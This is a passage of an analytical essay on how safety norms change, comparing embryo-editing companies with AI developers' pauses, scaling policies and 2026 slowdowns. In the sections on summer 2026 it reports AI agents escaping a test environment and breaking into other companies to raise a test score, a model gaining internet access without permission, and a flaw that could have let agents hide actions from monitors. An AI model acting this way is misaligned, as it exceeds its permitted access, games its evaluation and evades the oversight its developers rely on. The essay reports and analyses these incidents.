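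But the companies still take some account of the norm. American law still bars regulators from considering a trial, and Tie hopes to produce enough safety data to persuade Congress to change it. Preventive denies a report that it had already found a couple, and promises not to bring a baby to term before it has done enough research. Both companies accept that safety must come first and dispute only whether scientists can achieve it soon. Tie also opposes the norm on moral grounds, calling embryo editing a "moral imperative", according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. The same article mentions a July 2026 survey in which more Europeans favoured embryo editing than opposed it.

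On the argument account, whether people keep to a norm when breaking it pays should depend on why they accept it. Those who object to embryo editing only because it is unsafe should drop their objection if good evidence shows that it is safe, even if they gain nothing from it. That would not be giving in to temptation, because the norm's conditions would have been met. Others have objections that don't depend on safety. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, also cite unresolved ethical questions and a lack of medical need, since most couples at risk can use IVF and choose an embryo without the disease. People persuaded by these arguments should keep objecting even if editing becomes safe and profitable.

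Enhancement would be a harder test. Tie says she has no interest in editing embryos for traits such as intelligence, but she currently gives up nothing by promising this, because nobody can do it reliably. Such pledges can fail once keeping them requires a sacrifice, as some AI companies' commitments to pause did. Other companies already screen embryos for IQ and height, so some parents seem likely to pay for enhancement. If an edit could safely add ten points to a child's IQ, a company that refused to sell it would lose those customers to clinics abroad that offered it.

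## What has changed safety norms among AI developers?

Companies that develop advanced AI already face the test that embryo-editing companies may face later, because a developer that holds back a model for safety reasons can quickly lose customers to a rival. Since 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, dropped the promise, and then delayed a model anyway. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has paused training twice. The main steps came in this order:

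| Date | Step | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | An open letter asks for a six-month pause, and no leading developer agrees | Rapid progress, but no incident |
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind | Months of public argument |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the promise | Stronger competition |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees ask for the means to slow AI down | OpenAI discloses a serious incident a week earlier |
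| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | The same incident |
| Mid-September 2026 | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI call for slower development | The same incident, and faster progress |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training for 11 days, and companies sign a voluntary accord | A second incident at OpenAI |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks | No new incident, according to Anthropic |

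### The pause that nobody took

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter to ask all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted developers to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused to stop.

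No leading developer announced the six-month pause that the letter called for. Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, though he added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind accepted much of the letter's argument but rejected the norm of pausing. In May they signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not commit them to any specific action, whereas a six-month pause could have made them lose their place in the market. Musk launched his own AI company that July.

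In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers had no good use for the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their safety to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

Amodei has a point about research, but the signatories had suggested using the pause to establish shared rules and outside auditing. Neither required more capable models to study, and Amodei now proposes both. In 2023 Anthropic was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and a pause would have held it back before it had many customers. By 2026 it was one of the leaders and could slow down with less risk to its business. The argument for slowing down had also become stronger, so either could explain why Amodei changed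 his mind.

### A promise made and withdrawn

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set out capability levels and the protections each one required. If Anthropic couldn't put the protections in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause.

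No law required this promise and no disaster preceded it, so argument explains it better than any other cause. But a young company could also hope that a reputation for caution would attract staff and customers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own frameworks. According to GovAI, these frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This resembles the norm life cycle, in which a few early adopters persuade others and a rule eventually becomes law.

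Anthropic then replaced its policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" and said that more than two years of use had shown both benefits and shortcomings. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic thinks everyone should do from what it will do alone, with a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

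Anthropic's old promise to pause whatever its rivals did implied that, in the inequality m + s·p ≥ c, its conviction (m) was at least as large as the cost of pausing (c). Bicchieri would call that a moral rule. The new policy makes a pause depend on competitors. A large lead over them lowers c, because customers have no better alternative during the pause.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is good evidence for the materialist account. Nobody had shown that the promise was based on a mistake about the danger. Anthropic made it when a pause was a remote possibility, and withdrew it when competition was intense and a pause might have been necessary.

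Anthropic's defenders can give a reason for the change that doesn't depend on profit. If a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on, the world may be no safer. RogerDearnaley gives an example in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), in which a developer thinks powerful AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if that developer builds it quickly, but only 60 per cent if somebody else does. On those estimates, stopping alone would make things worse.

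The arithmetic is right, but every developer can make the same calculation with itself as the careful one. A company with revenue to lose would also prefer this conclusion. Elizabeth Anderson's warning about people who find it hard to tell what they want from what is right applies here, even if everyone involved is sincere.

### The summer of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a closed testing environment. To score higher on a cybersecurity test, they had broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay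 that Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it intended to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company used the time to secure its research systems and monitor more of what its models did. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources toward safety.

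The incident clearly led to this pause, but it doesn't explain the employees' letter as easily. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

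Collecting more than a thousand signatures at four rival companies probably takes longer than a week, so the organisers may well have begun before they knew about the break-ins. The news could still have persuaded many people to sign. If the drafts or the dates of the signatures become public, they will help show how much of the support came from the news.

The employees also asked for much less than the signatories of 2023. They wanted a slowdown to be possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That made the letter easy for companies to support, since they could do so and still train their next models as planned. In a statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said the world would need to control the rate of progress "at some point in the future".

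### From pausing to pacing

In his September essay, Amodei went further and argued that companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Progress had become much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and in the break-ins at Hugging Face, a group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

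He proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access that employees have, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

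The first step could let each developer see whether its rivals were complying, which is usually difficult with a safety norm. The second step is harder, because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself but insisted that this did not mean stopping. He accepted that safety work would slow progress and said "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He also said that companies could start without a new law or an antitrust exemption. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also welcomed "deliberate pacing".

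Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness* reports that President Trump had just rejected calls for a slowdown, saying the United States had to stay ahead of China. Altman and Nadella therefore went against what the president wanted when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal. They were not simply giving in to official pressure, though they may have expected it to come later.

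Developers can agree to pace AI development more easily than to pause it, because outsiders can check whether training has stopped. Nobody knows how fast a company would otherwise have gone, so a developer can claim to be pacing itself while working at nearly full speed. This vagueness probably helped rivals agree, but it also makes the agreement hard to enforce.

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet without permission, and the company halted training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls this the company's second pause in three months. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

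On 29 September, while that pause was still in force, Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord came 17 days after his first essay and nine days after OpenAI's second incident, so close to both that the dates don't show which mattered more.

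The evaluators have already found problems that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. In October two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

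Evaluators may still get less access than promised. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the commitment excellent but says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators everything an employee would see, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. If he is right, competition has weakened even the measure meant to show companies that their competitors are being careful.

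### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, when a model acquires its basic abilities. He said the company wanted to improve security and alignment, which is how well the model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

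The six-week delay takes staff as well as time away from improving the models' capabilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from that work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay could use up much of a company's lead.

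Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on making later models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Neither company had proposed anything so restrictive in 2023.

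### How competition limited the slowdown

A materialist can point out that each slowdown ended, or was due to end, before it did much damage to the company's position. One of OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and another lasted 11 days, though the hold on its largest run was longer. Anthropic's delay will be longer, but the company is continuing smaller experiments, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the lost time. Both companies also kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the month it announced the delay, according to the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

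The waiting period is the clearest example. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic waits 14. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors who want new models as soon as possible. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the period.

A developer can sincerely recommend a longer wait than it will accept alone. Suppose it loses 0.1 for each day it waits, its conviction m is 2, and the value s it places on its rivals' compliance is 6.

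| Length of wait | c | Share of rivals that must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.4 | None |
| 60 days | 6 | 67% |
| 90 days | 9 | More than 100% |

The developer will wait 14 days whatever its rivals do, but it will wait 60 days only if it expects two-thirds of them to do the same. It won't wait 90 days even if all of them do, because that wait costs 9 and the left side of the inequality reaches only 8. A fine worth 3 would reduce the cost to 6, and the developer would then wait 90 days if it expected two-thirds of its rivals to do so. This could be why Amodei says that only a law can ensure that companies in general comply.

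Supporting such a law can also serve a developer's commercial interests. A rule that binds every developer costs a careful company less than holding back alone would, and DuPont preferred an international limit on CFCs to an American one for the same reason. By November, Democrats were preparing to take control of Congress in January, so a developer that expected new rules had reason to help write them.

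The incidents changed the companies' interests as well as their beliefs. OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer whose models break into other companies risks lawsuits and may lose customers. Even managers who did not care about catastrophic risk would have had reason to stop and secure their systems.

AI developers may also have had less to lose by slowing down, for reasons unrelated to the incidents. RogerDearnaley suggests that American companies had made it harder for Chinese ones to train their models on the output of American models, a technique called distillation, and so worried less that Chinese companies would catch up. This is one reader's guess, and Amodei still says that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. But if it is true, Anthropic acted in November much as its February policy implied it would,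 by slowing down when it thought competitors were less likely to catch up.

Anthropic's stock market listing complicates the materialist account. The company raised $81.3 billion on 19 November and announced the delay 11 days later, when it had new shareholders to please. Its shares rose 5 per cent that day. Investors may have thought the delay would cost the company little or protect it from something worse, but one day's trading may also reflect unrelated news.

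### Why people read the incident as a warning

The break-ins in July injured nobody, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. They could act as a focusing event only if somebody explained what greater harm such agents could do. Without that explanation, the obvious response would have been to repair the faulty test environment.

AI researchers had argued for years that a system trained to achieve a goal might pursue it in ways its developers didn't want, and that this would become more dangerous as the system became more capable. Amodei applies this reasoning to the incident. He accepts that the agents did little damage, but thinks a more capable group with similar goals could do an enormous amount, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He adds that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

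The companies did more than make repairs. OpenAI delayed its largest training run, and Altman says it now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a run will be safe, before some runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. Anthropic moved staff from work that brings in new customers. These decisions make more sense if executives believed at least part of the long-standing argument than if they only wanted to prevent a repeat of the break-in.

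Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that argument changed safety norms, because the company says no incident prompted it. But the delay came only four months after the July break-ins, which Amodei had already named as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The argument had also been available since before 2023, so it can't by itself explain why executives acted on it in 2026. The decision may have needed both the argument and the incident.

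Moral arguments can change a company's safety norms by persuading its employees, even if they don't persuade investors or executives. AI companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers, and many of them care about safety. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

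If he is right, conviction among researchers lowers c for their employers, because a careless company would find it harder to hire. Argument would then be an indirect cause, as it was in the British campaign against slavery. The employees' letter suggests that such a minority exists and is fairly large, but it doesn't show that they would leave over a broken promise. The claim about recruitment also comes from an executive who has an interest in its being true.

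The race to the top also depends on a company staying among the leading developers. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leader and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Thezvi objects that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and thinks even Anthropic's best practices are inadequate.

### What outsiders can't yet tell

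Most of the evidence about motives comes from the companies themselves, and executives have good reason to describe a delay as principled, whatever caused it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a deception. Neither reader could check Anthropic's motives, though evaluators with good access might be able to.

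The slowdowns also have no proper comparison group. OpenAI and Anthropic heard the same arguments, learned of the same incidents and responded to each other's announcements. Meta employees signed the letter too, but PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's acceleration. If Meta kept speeding up after hearing the same arguments, that would suggest argument alone was not enough. But Meta had not had OpenAI's incident and may have been further behind, so comparing the companies can't show whether belief or interest led to the slowdowns.

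It is also too early to say whether pacing is a norm in Bicchieri's sense. Many people in the industry now say developers ought to slow down when safety work falls behind, but it is unclear whether managers at one company expect other companies to do so. No one has yet seen what happens to a developer that openly refuses.

January 2027 could provide better evidence. Anthropic has promised to extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security. If a rival releases a much better model in December and Anthropic still waits, it will have kept to its conviction despite a real sacrifice. If it starts training on schedule, that will prove little, because the security work may be finished.

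### Can norms form as fast as the technology changes?

Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how conventions spread, argues in *Shaping New Norms for AI* (2024) that AI changes much faster than norms usually form. He distinguishes norms that formal authorities impose, norms that informal institutions promote, and norms that emerge as people adjust to one another without central direction. The last kind may take especially long to settle, because people have to learn what others do before they can expect it.

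AI developers can rewrite their own rules quickly. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company published version 3.0 in February and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, four revisions in less than five months. Frequent revision is useful when the danger keeps changing, but it gives competitors little time to form stable expectations. A rival that came to expect in 2025 that Anthropic would pause would have been wrong by spring 2026.

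Dangers can also arise at a stage of development that the rules don't cover. Altman says the frameworks that companies wrote in earlier years concentrated on the risks of releasing a finished model. Companies had spent nearly three years building a norm about release when, in July and September, a more urgent problem began inside OpenAI, before it had released the models involved.

Yet support for slowing down spread fast once it began. The heads of the two leading companies went from rejecting a pause to slowing their own training in a little over three years, and most of that change happened between July and November 2026. By comparison, 13 years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper on CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. AI has only a handful of leading developers, so a few executives can change what most of the industry does. Having so few developers also makes the norm fragile, because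 one company with a high threshold can undo it, as in the example of the twelve competing firms.

Progress may become faster still. According to UNN, a METR study from November found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If a year's progress takes six months, a norm that needs two years to settle has to last through four years' worth of technical change. Waiting periods like Anthropic's would therefore not only reduce the immediate risk but also give companies and governments more time to learn what to expect of one another.

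Legislation is slower than a company's own policy but harder to abandon. Amodei's November proposals would require developers to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. This would extend the rules to the stage where the 2026 incidents happened. The proposals would also let a regulator block the release of a model that was too dangerous. Congress had not passed such a law by early December, and by the time it does, the most serious risks may have moved to another stage. A regulator with the power to revise the rules could respond faster, but companies would lobby it over each revision.
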